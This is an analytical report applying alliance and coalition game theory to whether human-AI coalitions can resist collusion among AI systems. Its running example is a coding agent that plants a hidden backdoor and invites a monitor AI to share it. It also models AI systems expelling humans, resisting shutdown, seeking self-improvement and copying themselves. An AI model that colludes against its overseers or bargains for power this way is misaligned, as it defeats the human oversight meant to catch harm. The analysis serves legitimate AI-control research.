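# Whether coalitions between humans and AI systems can hold against collusion among the AI systems

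## Background: humans, AI systems and the choice of allies

A coalition is a group of parties that act together and divide what they gain. Many plans for living safely with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depend on coalitions between people and some AI systems. Developers would pay AI systems for honest work, reward them for informing on other AI systems, or have them monitor one another. These plans work only if the AI systems on the human side stay there. Whether they would stay is partly a question about AI and partly an older question about alliances, which political scientists have studied mainly between states.

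The smallest case has three parties. The staff of a software company use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code with little supervision. Because they cannot read every line themselves, they also use a monitor, a second AI system that checks the coding agent's work and reports to them. The coding agent submits a change that contains a hidden way into the company's servers, along with a message to the monitor proposing that both systems use it. The monitor can report the change, approve it and share in the access, or let it through without comment and take no further part.

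The human coalition holds if the monitor reports the change, and keeps reporting when the coding agent has more to offer, when the staff are unlikely to find out, and when both systems have become more capable. It fails if the monitor knowingly lets the change through, whether or not it joins in, because the staff lose their protection. Overlooking the hidden entrance is a mistake that a more skilful monitor would avoid, but more skill does not help if the monitor has sided with the coding agent. The staff can also break the coalition, for instance by promising the monitor something in return for its reports and then withholding it.

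This test leaves open why the monitor reports. Training may have given it a tendency to report in all circumstances, or it may report because it benefits from doing so. The coalition counts as holding in either case, but a trained tendency would probably fail in situations unlike those in training. An incentive, which is what alliance theory mostly concerns, would probably fail when someone makes the monitor a better offer.

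An AI system is *misaligned* if it has goals that conflict with those its developers or users intended. The coding agent in the example is misaligned, and the monitor may be too. Researchers use *collusion* in several senses, but here it means cooperation among AI systems against the interests of the humans they should be serving. Two AI systems that divide up a programming job for the staff are cooperating but not colluding. *Realignment* is a party's move from one coalition to another, here from the human side to that of other AI systems. *Leverage* is the ability to withhold something the other side needs or to make things worse for it. The monitor has leverage over the coding agent because it can expose the agent, and over the staff because they need its reports, though it has much less over the staff if they can quickly replace it with another monitor.

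### Why alliance theory applies

An *alliance*, as the term is used here, is a coalition based on promises of future support that no higher authority enforces, so it lasts only while each member prefers it to the alternatives. Unlike a firm whose auditor takes a bribe, two states that have promised to defend each other have no court above them to turn to, and each must judge for itself whether the other will keep its word. Niou and Ordeshook (1994), in *Alliances in Anarchic International Systems*, objected that traditional cooperative game theory, the mathematics of how groups form and share their winnings, ignores the problem of enforcement. Their model defines an alliance by conduct, as a group whose members follow "collective security strategies" toward one another but not toward outsiders. By that standard, a treaty that nobody acts on is not an alliance, and a monitor's statement that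 it is loyal to the staff matters little compared with how it responds to the coding agent's offer.

The staff have some authority over the monitor because they can retrain it or shut it down. But they can punish only what they detect, and they use the monitor to check what they cannot see themselves. In those cases they depend on the monitor's preferences, much as a state depends on its ally's. The monitor also depends on the staff's preferences, since it cannot sue them for breaking a promise.

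Parties in this position can miss a bargain that would suit both. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein explains why, using a model of war that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. Two sides dispute a pot of resources. Fighting gives each side a chance of winning the whole pot, minus what it loses in the fight, while a bargain gives each a guaranteed share and destroys nothing. Some bargain should therefore leave both better off than war. Wars happen anyway, Goldstein explains, when the sides disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep the terms. The second case is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides would gain from a bargain but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it. The staff might be glad to guarantee the monitor's continued operation in exchange for its reports, and the monitor might be glad to accept,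 but the deal can still fall through if the monitor has no reason to expect the staff to honour it once the coding agent is gone.

Alliance theory also offers several accounts of how a state picks its side. Kenneth Waltz gave the standard modern statement of balance-of-power theory in 1979. He argued that states that are free to choose "flock to the weaker side" because the stronger side is the one that threatens them. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, adds a bargaining motive. A state that would make the weaker coalition the stronger one by joining it can hold out for a larger share of what the coalition wins.

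Stephen Walt thought that power alone predicted alliances poorly. In a study of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, *Testing theories of alliance formation*, Walt (1988) concluded that states ally against whichever state threatens them most. The threat depends on that state's power, how near it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive its intentions appear. In 1950, for example, the United States produced about 40 percent of the world's output and the Soviet Union about 13.5 percent, and the United States had a large advantage at sea and in the air. If other states had followed a rule of joining the weaker side, they would have allied with the Soviet Union. Yet by the 1980s the American coalition had more than three times the economic output of the Soviet one. Alliances against a threat also tend to end when the threat does. McCallion (2024), in *Grand strategy*, describes them as usually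 temporary and treats the seemingly permanent American alliances of the Cold War as the exception.

States also ally for a share of the gains. Political scientists call joining the stronger side bandwagoning, and many had understood it as giving in to a threat. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argues that states more often bandwagon to get something they want, whether or not anyone threatens them, and that they balance to keep what they already have. He also describes the state that holds the balance between two rivals, which can preserve the stalemate or act as kingmaker by joining whichever rival offers it more.

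These accounts predict different behavior from the monitor. If it allied against power, it would side with the coding agent while the staff were stronger, and with the staff only when the AI systems were stronger. If it allied against threat, it would oppose whichever side seemed more likely to alter, replace or delete it. If it allied for gain, it would join the side that offered more and seemed likely to win, and leave when that changed. The disagreement matters for what humans should do, because they can change how threatening they look and how much they offer more easily than they can change who is stronger. These predictions extrapolate from states, which nearly always act to survive. An AI system that did nothing to preserve itself would have no reason to balance against anyone.

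### What the comparison assumes, and where it strains

Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems that have goals that conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humans. Strategic reasoning means anticipating what other agents will do and planning accordingly. He excludes much weaker systems because they pose little danger, and much stronger ones because they would have no need to bargain with people.

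The three-party case assumes only that AI systems act as if they pursue goals, that these goals can differ between systems, and that the systems' actions can affect humans. The monitor needs to be in a position where its silence does harm, but it doesn't need the power of a state.

The argument requires only that the monitor behave as if it wants something, so it makes no claim about consciousness. A chess player can predict a program's moves by supposing that it wants to protect its queen, and the prediction works whether or not the program experiences anything. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano takes a similar view of descriptions of AI designs as groups of imaginary people. In Christiano (2015), *On heterogeneous objectives*, the people are a metaphor for optimization, the process by which developers search for a model that scores well on some objective.

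Engineers already build AI systems with different objectives. Christiano's example is the generative adversarial network, in which one part produces imitations of real data, such as photographs, and the other tries to tell the imitations from the originals. Systems with different objectives may still cooperate, just as countries with different interests can form alliances, but the differences make it reasonable to ask who would side with whom. Goldstein mostly sets that question aside. He intends his analysis to cover a single powerful AI system, a swarm of identical ones, or a union of different ones, and takes the AI side as given. This report treats the membership of that union as uncertain.

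The comparison between AI systems and states is imperfect in several ways, one of which is that AI systems can be copied. Humans can run a thousand copies of the same AI monitor, and it is unclear whether alliance theory should treat them as a thousand parties or as one. If the copies respond alike, an offer that wins over one will probably win over the rest, whereas when one state defects, its neighbours still decide for themselves.

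Retraining has no good parallel among states. A government can press or bribe an ally, but it cannot directly change the ally's goals. Developers can try to do this to an AI system by retraining it. That gives them a remedy that no state has, but it also makes any deal with the system less reliable, because its goals may change after it makes a promise. The power to switch a system off is similarly one-sided for as long as it works. A developer's staff can threaten an AI monitor with shutdown, and the monitor normally cannot threaten them with anything comparable.

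Humans can also inspect AI systems to some extent. They can search the messages that the systems exchange, examine the systems' internal computations, and stage a false offer of collusion to see how a monitor responds. States don't have this kind of access to their allies. But it is unclear how much the access reveals, and Goldstein counts the difficulty of interpreting AI systems among the reasons why humans and AI systems would misjudge each other.

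The largest difference is that humans choose the conditions in which AI systems meet. They decide how many systems work on a task, which of them can communicate, and what each one knows. States have no such control over their neighbours. Snyder's model of alliances assumes that states are roughly equal in strength, that none can be sure of the others' intentions, and that nobody has time to form an alliance once a war has begun. He notes that weaker states would have different motives for allying. Humans and AI systems are unequal in almost every respect, and each side has advantages, since the staff control the servers while the monitor reads code far faster than they do. The assumption about time may apply better to humans and AI systems, because people who wait until AI systems have acted together could be too late to win one of them over.

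### How the question arose

Early writers mostly pictured humans on one side and machines on the other. Alan Turing wrote around 1951 that people "should have to expect the machines to take control". The engineer Eric Drexler dates a different picture to a conversation with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler writes that Minsky urged him to publish the idea that people could get trustworthy answers from several untrustworthy AI systems by having them check one another.

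In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a hierarchy could remain stable if less capable AI systems supervised more capable ones and a few humans sat at the top. In a 2015 essay, Christiano asked the narrower question of whether AI systems built for different objectives would end up colluding. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who had warned against expecting several AI systems to be safe where one was not. Drexler returned to the subject in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), asking whether designers could prevent collusion among AI systems that answer questions. In 2022, Drexler and Yudkowsky argued online over whether humans could rely on much smarter AI systems to refuse to cooperate with one another.

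Until then the discussion had concerned hypothetical systems. As AI agents came to work alongside one another, it turned to the practical question of when AI systems already in use will cooperate without permission, and against whom.

In late 2026, developers run AI systems as agents, alone or in large teams, often on software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They also use AI systems to check the work and conduct of other AI systems, as the monitor does in the three-party case.

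## When a coalition holds without anyone to enforce it

A monitor with no loyalty to the staff may still refuse the coding agent's offer if it expects the coding agent to turn on it once the staff are out of the way. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modeled this reasoning formally in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), and published the final version in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. They studied which groups can stay in power where no court or constitution protects the members from one another. They had juntas and ruling parties in mind, but the model requires only that each member has some power and cares about its own share, so it can also describe people and AI systems.

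### The model

Each party's power is a number, which might represent votes, soldiers or control of computers. A group's power is the sum of its members' power. Within any coalition, a subgroup wins if its power exceeds a fraction α of the coalition's total, where α is at least one half and below one. A winning subgroup can expel everyone else, and expelled parties permanently lose their power and receive nothing. The parties that remain at the end divide a prize in proportion to their power. For an AI system, expulsion might mean shutdown or retraining, and for humans it would mean losing the ability to correct or stop the AI systems.

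In each round of the game, a randomly chosen party proposes a subgroup to rule, and the members of that subgroup vote. If those in favour hold more than a share α of the total power, everyone outside the subgroup leaves and the remaining parties play another round. The game ends when they keep the coalition as it is. Promises aren't binding, so after two parties expel a third, one may try to expel the other in the next round, and every party foresees this when it votes.

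A coalition is *self-enforcing* if it contains no smaller group that is both strong enough to win and itself self-enforcing. Because the definition refers to itself, it has to be applied to the smallest groups first. A party on its own is self-enforcing, because nobody is left to expel it. A pair is self-enforcing if neither member alone has more than α of the pair's power. A group of three is self-enforcing if every party or pair inside it either lacks the power to win or is not self-enforcing. The same test applies to larger groups.

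A coalition can survive even when some of its members have the power to break it, if every subgroup strong enough to take over would itself break up afterwards. The members who would lose in that second round refuse to take part in the first. Such a coalition is called self-enforcing. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, apart from exact ties, any distribution of power among the members leads to exactly one ruling coalition, which forms after at most one round of expulsions. If the whole group is self-enforcing, it stays together. Otherwise, the self-enforcing group with the least total power that is still strong enough to win takes over, because each member's share is largest there.

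When α is one half, the stronger member of an unequal pair can always expel the weaker one. The paper concludes that three-person juntas should therefore be more common than two-person ones. A human group that shares power with a single AI system is like a two-person junta, and the stronger side can end the arrangement.

### Humans and two AI systems

Suppose humans have power 5, AI one has 4 and AI two has 3, with α at one half. AI one could be the coding agent and AI two the monitor. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured people and AI systems on a common scale of power. The total is 12, so a group needs more than 6 to win. No party has that much alone, but any two do. The AI systems together have 7, enough to expel the humans.

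If the two AIs expelled the humans, the total power would fall to 7, and AI one would hold more than half of it. AI one would then expel AI two and keep the whole prize. AI two would reject the pact, because it gets a quarter of the prize while all three stay together and would get nothing after the second expulsion. Neither AI would join the humans against the other, because the humans' power of 5 would beat AI one's 4 or AI two's 3 in the next round. All three therefore stay together. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses the same three powers as an example of a stable group.

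AI two stays because it needs the humans as a counterweight to AI one, even if it has no loyalty to them. Egorov and Sonin describe a related mechanism from the work of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which members of a ruling coalition stick with their leader because they cannot be sure that a challenger would keep them. The challenger has to offer them more to make up for that risk. AI two would have three sevenths of the prize if its pact with AI one lasted, but it should accept the pact only if it thinks the chance of it lasting is above seven twelfths, or about 58 percent.

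Two changes to the example overturn the result. If AI one grows to 9, it has more than half of the total of 17 and wins alone. At 6, 7 or 8, the three still stay together, although AI one's share increases. If the AI systems can bind themselves to act as one, they can use their combined 7 to exclude the humans, who have 5, without fear that one AI system will then push out the other.

Equality between the AI systems has the same effect as a binding promise. If each has power 4, together they hold 8 of the total 13 and can expel the humans. Neither can then expel the other, because neither has more than half of the remaining power, so their pact lasts without enforcement. Exact equality is rare among states, but two AI systems that run the same model on the same hardware come close to it. Equality could also help the humans. If they and AI one each had power 4 and AI two had 3, the humans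 and AI one would form the lasting pair.

### When strength is a disadvantage

Two of the paper's cases show that the strongest party is not always safe. When the powers are 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker parties have 12 of the total 22 and form a self-enforcing group, so they expel the strongest. When the powers are 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three weaker parties also have a majority, with 13 out of 23, but they would not stay together, because the party with 7 could then expel the other two. The parties with 4, 7 and 10 form a lasting group instead and expel the weakest.

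If humans had 10 in the first case, the three weaker AI systems would remove them. If humans had 3, 4 or 5, they would be in the group that removes the AI system with 10. In the second case, humans would be safe with 10, 7 or 4 and lose only with 2. Whether humans are safe therefore depends less on their rank than on whether the other parties can keep each other in check. Humans could even gain by becoming weaker. If they had 4.5 instead of 10 in the first case, they would form the lasting majority with the least combined power, together with the parties that have 3 and 4, and the party with 5 would be excluded.

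Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021), in *Too Big to Prevail*, found a similar disadvantage among people. They recruited 240 participants at Wuhan University and had them divide a prize in groups of four. Three weak players had 4 votes each, and a strong player had either 7 or 9. Neither number was a majority, so the strong player needed at least one partner. In some sessions, the players made a binding agreement on the division as they formed a coalition. In others, they formed the coalition first and then voted on the division, which needed more than two thirds of the coalition's votes to pass. A strong player with 9 votes could therefore impose any division on a single weak partner, but one with 7 votes could not.

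When the players divided the prize after forming a coalition, the strong player was in the winning coalition 93 percent of the time with 7 votes but only 49 percent of the time with 9. Its average payoff fell from 47 to 32 percent of the prize. With binding agreements, a strong player with 9 votes was in the winning coalition about 95 percent of the time. Letting the players exchange promises first did not help. Strong players with 9 votes asked for an average of 49 percent of the prize in their messages, but demanded 70 percent once the coalition had formed.

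The experiment differs from the 2006 model in having one vote on the division instead of repeated expulsions, but it supports the model's central prediction that weaker parties avoid a partner who could later take everything. Humans who could shut an AI system down at will would look like such a partner to that system, and so would a dominant AI system to a weaker one.

### Adding, removing and copying members

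Acemoglu and colleagues show that under majority rule, adding one member to a self-enforcing coalition, or removing one, always leaves a group that is not self-enforcing. If a newcomer joins, either the old members or the newcomer will have more power, and the stronger side can expel the other and be self-enforcing on its own. The same argument covers removal, because a group that is self-enforcing without a certain member cannot also be self-enforcing with that member.

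When a new party joins a coalition, an existing member can be the one that loses its place. Suppose an AI system with power 2 joins the humans with 5, AI one with 4 and AI two with 3. The three AI systems now hold 9 of the 14 units, and none of them can dominate the other two, so they can expel the humans and stay together. AI two previously needed the humans to protect it from AI one, but now the new AI system provides that protection, even though it is weaker than either of them.

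Removing a member can be just as disruptive. Egorov and Sonin illustrate this with the Soviet leadership, giving Stalin power 20, Beria 10, and Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin 3, 4 and 5. The group of five is stable. The other four could outvote Stalin by 22 to 20, but they would need Beria, and the remaining three would then eliminate him. Once Stalin died in 1953, those three did eliminate Beria. The economists chose the numbers to fit the story, however, and the model does not fit what came next. Under the model, the three survivors should have been stable, but Khrushchev had pushed out both of the others by 1958.

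This fragility is more serious for AI systems than for states, because a developer can add copies or remove members in minutes. Egorov and Sonin find that under majority rule, a group of exactly equal members is stable only if its size is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). A group of three fails because any two members can expel the third and then stay together. A group of four lasts because the three members who could expel the fourth would be unstable themselves. If the members differ slightly in strength, so that no two are equal, the stable sizes become 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.

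Adding humans to such a group gives equally erratic results. The table shows the model's results, with α at one half, for groups of humans with power 5 and copies of one AI system with power 3 each.

| Number of copies | Copies exactly equal, each acting for itself | Copies slightly unequal, each acting for itself | Copies acting as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans expel the copy | Humans expel the copy | Humans expel the copy |
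| 2 | Copies expel the humans | All stay | Copies expel the humans |
| 3 | All stay | Copies expel the humans | Copies expel the humans |
| 4 | Copies expel the humans | Three copies expel the humans and the fourth copy | Copies expel the humans |

No developer could choose the number of copies precisely enough to rely on the favourable entries, especially since those entries are in different places in the first two columns. The last column may be the most realistic, because copies of the same model tend to respond alike. If they act as one, each additional copy makes a single rival more powerful.

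A higher threshold can protect the humans. If a group needs more than two thirds of the power to expel anyone, it needs more than 8 of the 12 units in the original example. The two AI systems have 7 together, so they cannot expel the humans. The humans and AI one have 9, so they can expel AI two. Their pair then lasts because the humans' 5 units are less than two thirds of the remaining 9, too few to expel AI one. In practice, the threshold α would depend on how much easier it is to defend a position than to take one. If humans could hold on to their servers and power supplies against a somewhat stronger opponent, a pact among AI systems would need more than a bare majority of power to succeed.

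### Other theories of which coalitions form

In 1962 the political scientist William Riker proposed a simpler rule, that people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger" (quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*). Extra members would only take a share of the prize. The rule applies where one side's gain is the other's loss and members can pay each other. If the humans have 5 units of power and the two AI systems have 4 and 3, the rule favours a coalition of the AI systems, whose combined 7 units are the smallest majority. Acemoglu and colleagues also look for the smallest majority, but only among groups that would last, so the humans stay in. Nearly all the coalitions in the experiment by Ke and colleagues were as small as possible, but Egorov and Sonin cite research that found relatively large ruling coalitions in Africa, with ethnic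 groups represented in proportion. Riker's mathematics was also disputed. Damiani's *The Development of Positive Political Theory* discusses a critique by Robert Butterworth, a reply by Kenneth Shepsle and a largely unpublished proof by Richard McKelvey.

Cooperative game theory instead tests whether any group could break away and give all its members more. If no group could, the division of the prize is in the *core*. When any two of three parties can take the whole prize, the core is empty, because a stable division would have to give each pair at least the whole prize. Each party belongs to two pairs, so the three shares would have to add up to at least one and a half prizes. Whatever the humans gave AI two, some pair could do better by breaking away. This instability arises from the assumption that a breakaway pair can agree on a division and keep to it. Acemoglu and colleagues show that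 their ruling coalition coincides with the core of a related game in which the parties cannot transfer their gains freely.

In an ordinary Nash equilibrium, no party gains by changing its strategy alone, but two AI systems might still gain by changing theirs together. In 1959, Robert Aumann proposed the stricter test that no group of any size can gain by a joint change. Moreno and Wooders (1996) consider this too strict, because it rejects agreements over breakaways that would themselves collapse. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) counts only self-enforcing breakaways, meaning those in which no smaller group of the defectors has a self-enforcing reason to defect again. In both this theory and Moreno and Wooders's, the second betrayal has to come from within the breakaway group, so an AI system that breaks away with another cannot later return to the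 humans.

### How far the assumptions hold

If the humans kept their 5 units of power after losing a vote, AI two could help AI one against them and then rejoin them as soon as AI one became a threat. Together, AI two and the humans would have 8 units against AI one's 4. Fear of being expelled next would no longer keep AI two on the human side, although the humans' loss would also be temporary. Expulsion is often reversible for AI systems, because developers can store a model and restart it later. Humans who lost control of powerful AI systems might have no comparable way to return. The model assumes that losses are permanent, so it fits best where the humans have the most to lose.

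Power may not add up as the model requires. The monitor's reports are much more useful to staff who can act on them than to anyone who cannot, so the staff and the monitor may be stronger together than the sum of their separate strengths. Two AI systems with the same skills may be weaker together than the sum of theirs. If the combined power of AI one and AI two were less than 5 instead of 7, they could not outweigh the humans.

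The parties must also know their relative strength. AI two refuses the pact because it knows that AI one would win the second round. If each AI system believed it was the stronger one, both would accept, each expecting to expel the other. Goldstein's first cause of war, disagreement about who would win, would then help unite the AI systems against the humans. Accurate information about which AI system is stronger would protect the humans, as long as the two were not equally strong.

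The coalition also depends on AI two looking ahead. AI two would have 43 percent of the prize, instead of 25, until AI one turned on it. A system that cared only about finishing its current task might accept that, because the task would end before the second round. People who play such games often fail to look ahead at first and improve with practice. An AI system might learn faster, but it could also learn that a particular partner never carries out the second expulsion.

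When the humans have 5 units against 4 and 3, they are safer if no one can make binding promises, because this keeps the AI systems apart. But when they have 10 units against 3, 4 and 5, the lack of binding promises hurts them, because a binding promise to the party with 3 would give them a partner and a majority of 13 out of 22. The humans would benefit most if they could bind themselves and the AI systems could not. However, it could be that only the AI systems can bind themselves, for instance if they could verify each other's code. Promises are even harder to make credible when one side expects to grow stronger.

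Finally, the model assumes that no party cares what happens to the others, which is not always true of human players. In the experiment by Ke and colleagues, when a strong player with 9 votes paired with a weak one and could have taken everything, the strong player offered the partner nothing in only 43 percent of cases. Concern for others could work for or against the humans. Suppose AI two places some value on AI one's share, perhaps because they have similar goals. Staying gives AI two a quarter of the prize and AI one a third, while the pact eventually gives AI one everything. AI two should accept its own expulsion if it values AI one's gains at more than three eighths of its own. But if it valued the humans' share as highly as AI one's, it would refuse the pact as long as it valued its own share more than theirs.

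## Shifting power and promises that do not bind

Humans with 5 units of power can keep a stable coalition with AI systems that have 4 and 3, but only while those numbers stay roughly the same. AI systems are improving quickly, and both sides know this when they make promises. An AI system that accepts a modest share today may be able to demand most of the prize later, so humans who expect this have an incentive to break with it while they still can. Political scientists have worked out when this incentive is strong enough to wreck a deal that would have suited both sides.

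### How a power shift removes a peaceful split

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out the bargaining model that Goldstein applies to AI. Suppose humans and a group of AI systems dispute a pot worth 1. Humans would win a fight with probability 0.9, and the fight would destroy 20 percent of the pot. Fighting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the humans and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to the AI systems. A peaceful split divides the whole pot, so any split that gives the humans between 0.72 and 0.92 leaves both sides better off than a fight. More generally, if one side wins with probability p and fighting destroys a fraction d, both sides prefer peace when that side's share is between p(1 − d) and p(1 − d) + d. This range has width d, so it exists however uneven the odds are.

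Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that such a bargain exists even when the prize is indivisible. Two sides that each want sole control of a data centre could draw lots, with each side's odds equal to its chance of winning a war, and save what the war would have destroyed. But the loser of the draw may refuse to hand over the data centre.

A shift in power over time causes the same trouble even when the prize is easy to divide. Suppose the pot is worth 1 in each of two periods, and a fight now settles who gets both. If the humans have a 0.9 chance of winning now and a fight leaves 0.8 of the pot, fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to them. If they keep the peace instead, the AI systems can give them at most the whole pot in the first period, which is worth 1. By the second period the AI systems are stronger and will leave the humans only what they could get by fighting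 then, which is 0.8 times their chance of winning. The humans therefore do better to fight now if that later chance is below 0.55, and can do better by waiting if it is above. At 0.1, for example, peace is worth at most 1.08, while at 0.6 it is worth up to 1.48.

Both sides would do better without the fight. It gives the AI systems only 0.16, whereas a steady split of 0.8 to 0.2 in both periods would give the humans 1.6 and the AI systems 0.4. But AI systems that would win a later fight with probability 0.9 could get 0.72 by force in the second period, so the humans cannot rely on their promise to accept 0.2. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. It may not expect to be attacked, and it need not doubt the other side's motives. He argues that Russia might have wished to promise Austria-Hungary restraint in the Balkans in 1914,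 but a stronger Russia would have been tempted to press its advantage whether or not it wanted conquest.

These figures assume that the AI systems dictate the terms in the second period. In Powell's version of the game, the declining side makes the offers, so the humans need to leave the AI systems only their fighting value. Peace is then worth up to 1.28 to the humans if their chance of winning falls to 0.1, and up to 1.68 if it falls to 0.6. They still fight in the first case and wait in the second, but the threshold below which they fight drops to 0.3. Making the offers therefore prevents some fights, though not when the shift in power is very large.

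Under Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side can secure by force grows by more than peace would save, which is 0.4 here. The AI systems' fighting value rises by 0.56 in the first case, from 0.16 to 0.72, but by only 0.16 in the second. Bargaining breaks down more easily when the relationship has no end date. If both sides care about the distant future nearly as much as the present, humans will fight whenever their chance of winning is about to fall by more than d/(1 − d), which is 25 percentage points when fighting destroys 20 percent. A fall from 0.9 to 0.6 would then be enough, because one good period matters little compared with many bad ones.

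A first-strike advantage works the same way, since a side that chooses to talk gives that advantage to its opponent. If fighting wastes 20 percent of what is at stake and both parties are patient, peace fails when striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 points. Humans would have such an advantage if they could cut the power without warning, and an AI system would have one if it could copy itself elsewhere before they did. Fearon doubts that this alone has started many wars, but thinks it leaves less room for a bargain. Powell also describes a side that could deter its opponent indefinitely but attacks because deterrence costs too much. He cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war. People who had to pay forever to supervise an AI system closely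 might likewise prefer to get rid of it.

In a coalition, the "fight" can simply be a shutdown. The staff of the software company might retire a monitor that has always reported honestly because they expect its next version to be too capable for them to control. The monitor has the reverse problem, because it will lose its leverage over the staff once the coding agent is gone. It therefore has a reason to get what it can from the staff or the coding agent before then.

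Historians disagree about how often this reasoning has caused wars. Fearon quotes A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but he also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that fear of decline is rarely enough to cause a war on its own. Fearon thinks that in 1914 this fear made German leaders more willing to risk a war they still hoped to avoid.

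### Why AI might shift power quickly

Goldstein argues that AI could produce larger and faster shifts in power than states have faced, for three reasons. Language models have improved predictably as developers used more data and computing power, so companies have a financial reason to keep adding both. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AI systems also increasingly help to improve AI systems, so each gain could speed up the next. Sudden shifts between states have often ended badly. Levy's examples include Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904 and the Iraqi nuclear programme. The speed of a shift matters as well as its size, because a declining side with little time cannot build up its own strength, find allies or come to terms with its rival.

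The shifts would also be hard to measure. Goldstein points out that a score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning a conflict, and that there are no earlier conflicts between humans and AI systems to learn from. The fighting might take place over data and networks, where neither side has much experience. He expects humans to be overconfident, because many assume that AI systems will always be tools and so put their own chance of victory close to 1. This uncertainty also makes bluffing more effective.

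Goldstein's point about measurement weakens his evidence for sudden shifts in power. If test scores are a poor measure of power, a sudden jump in a score, such as when a model abruptly learns arithmetic, need not mean a sudden jump in power. His argument depends on sudden jumps in the abilities that would decide a conflict, such as breaking into computers or running a business without help, and the research he cites on sudden improvement did not measure those.

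Goldstein's case is stronger where the bargain itself would change the balance of power. An AI system with almost any goal could pursue it better if it were more capable, so it might ask for permission to improve itself. Compromise does not settle such a dispute, because allowing limited self-improvement still allows a limited shift in power. An AI system that accepts an off-switch also gives up power, and has to trust humans not to use their stronger position to extract more. States have had this problem with strategic territory. His example is the Golan Heights in 1967, which would have given a decisive advantage to whichever side held them.

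Goldstein adds that humans and AI systems might find it hard to limit a conflict once it began. Enemies often respect limits they never negotiated, such as not crossing a river or not using poison gas, because each side can see the limit and expects the other to respect it. These limits tend to hold when both sides have something similar to lose. AI systems may have no cities or civilians that humans could offer to spare in return for the safety of their own.

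His remedies include capping the growth of AI capabilities, restricting the use of AI to improve AI, and more carefully measuring the abilities that matter in a conflict. The first two would directly help a human-AI coalition, because a promise made today is easier to believe if neither party's strength will change much by next year.

### Bargaining over a gradual shift

If power shifts in small steps, the two sides can adjust their bargain at each step. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled two states that repeatedly divide territory, where the land a state holds now determines its chance of winning a war in the next round. He proved that as long as a small transfer of land changes the odds only slightly, the states never fight, even though each concession invites another. In each round, one state demands just enough to leave the other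 indifferent between agreeing and fighting.

If small gains in territory have a large effect on the odds of winning a war, the state that starts out weaker loses its land bit by bit until little or nothing remains, and fighting is never worthwhile at any point. If territory has a small effect, the concessions stop at a rough balance. The outcome for humans would then depend heavily on how much influence an AI system gains from a little more computing power or access. If it gains a lot, humans could bargain peacefully and rationally at every step and still lose nearly everything.

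Fearon's model also allows for war if the odds of winning jump suddenly, for example when a state gains the far side of a mountain range. In his model, a jump of any size can be enough. Powell showed that this depends on how the model counts the losses from war. If fighting destroys a fixed fraction d of everything at stake, only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) guarantees a war, which is again 25 points for 20 percent waste. This strengthens the argument for bargaining, because conflict would be guaranteed only if an AI system became much more powerful in a single step, with no chance to renegotiate partway. Developers partly control the size of these steps, since they decide how much more capable each new model is and how much access it gets.

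Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, goes further and argues that even large, rapid shifts in power need not lead to war. In his model, two states can trade the sources of their power as well as the prize. The rising state gives up some of its future strength, so the declining one no longer has to trust its promises, and the two never fight, however large or fast the shift would otherwise have been. States bargain this way when they create demilitarised zones or limit missiles, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in a 1987 treaty. Such concessions do not always prevent war. One of Chadefaux's examples is France's decision on 30 July 1914 to pull its troops back ten kilometres from the German border, but Germany declared war on France four days later.

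An AI system could make the same kind of concession by accepting a limit on the computing power it may use or the number of copies it may run. But two of the model's conditions are hard to meet. In the basic model, weapons are useful only for fighting, so a side that gives them up loses nothing else. The skills that would make an AI system dangerous are often the ones that make it useful, so both the system and its developer have a reason to keep them. Chadefaux also finds that bargains over power can fail when there are more than two parties, or when one side cares more about the future than the other. The staff, the coding agent and the monitor are already three parties, and a rival company that refuses to limit its own AI systems would be a fourth.

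### Peace that leaves people worse off

A peaceful bargain between humans and AI may not be an improvement on life before AI. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when it would be. Biologists use *mutualism* to mean a relationship that benefits both partners, and Mohseni uses it for one that leaves humans and AI each better off than they would be without the other.

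Bargaining guarantees each side only its *disagreement payoff*, which is what it gets if bargaining fails. For humans, that can be less than they had before AI existed. Suppose human well-being before AI was 0.632, on a scale where 1 is the most that any amount of resources could provide. If a breakdown in bargaining would halve that, their disagreement payoff is 0.316. They should then accept a deal worth 0.4, even though they were better off before. Such a deal could avoid conflict and waste, and the humans would still wish they had never built the AI.

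Mohseni argues that humans will be better off than they were before AI only if they have enough leverage over AI or it cares enough about them. He assumes human leverage shrinks as AI becomes more capable, and concludes that in the end only the AI's care can keep the relationship good for people.

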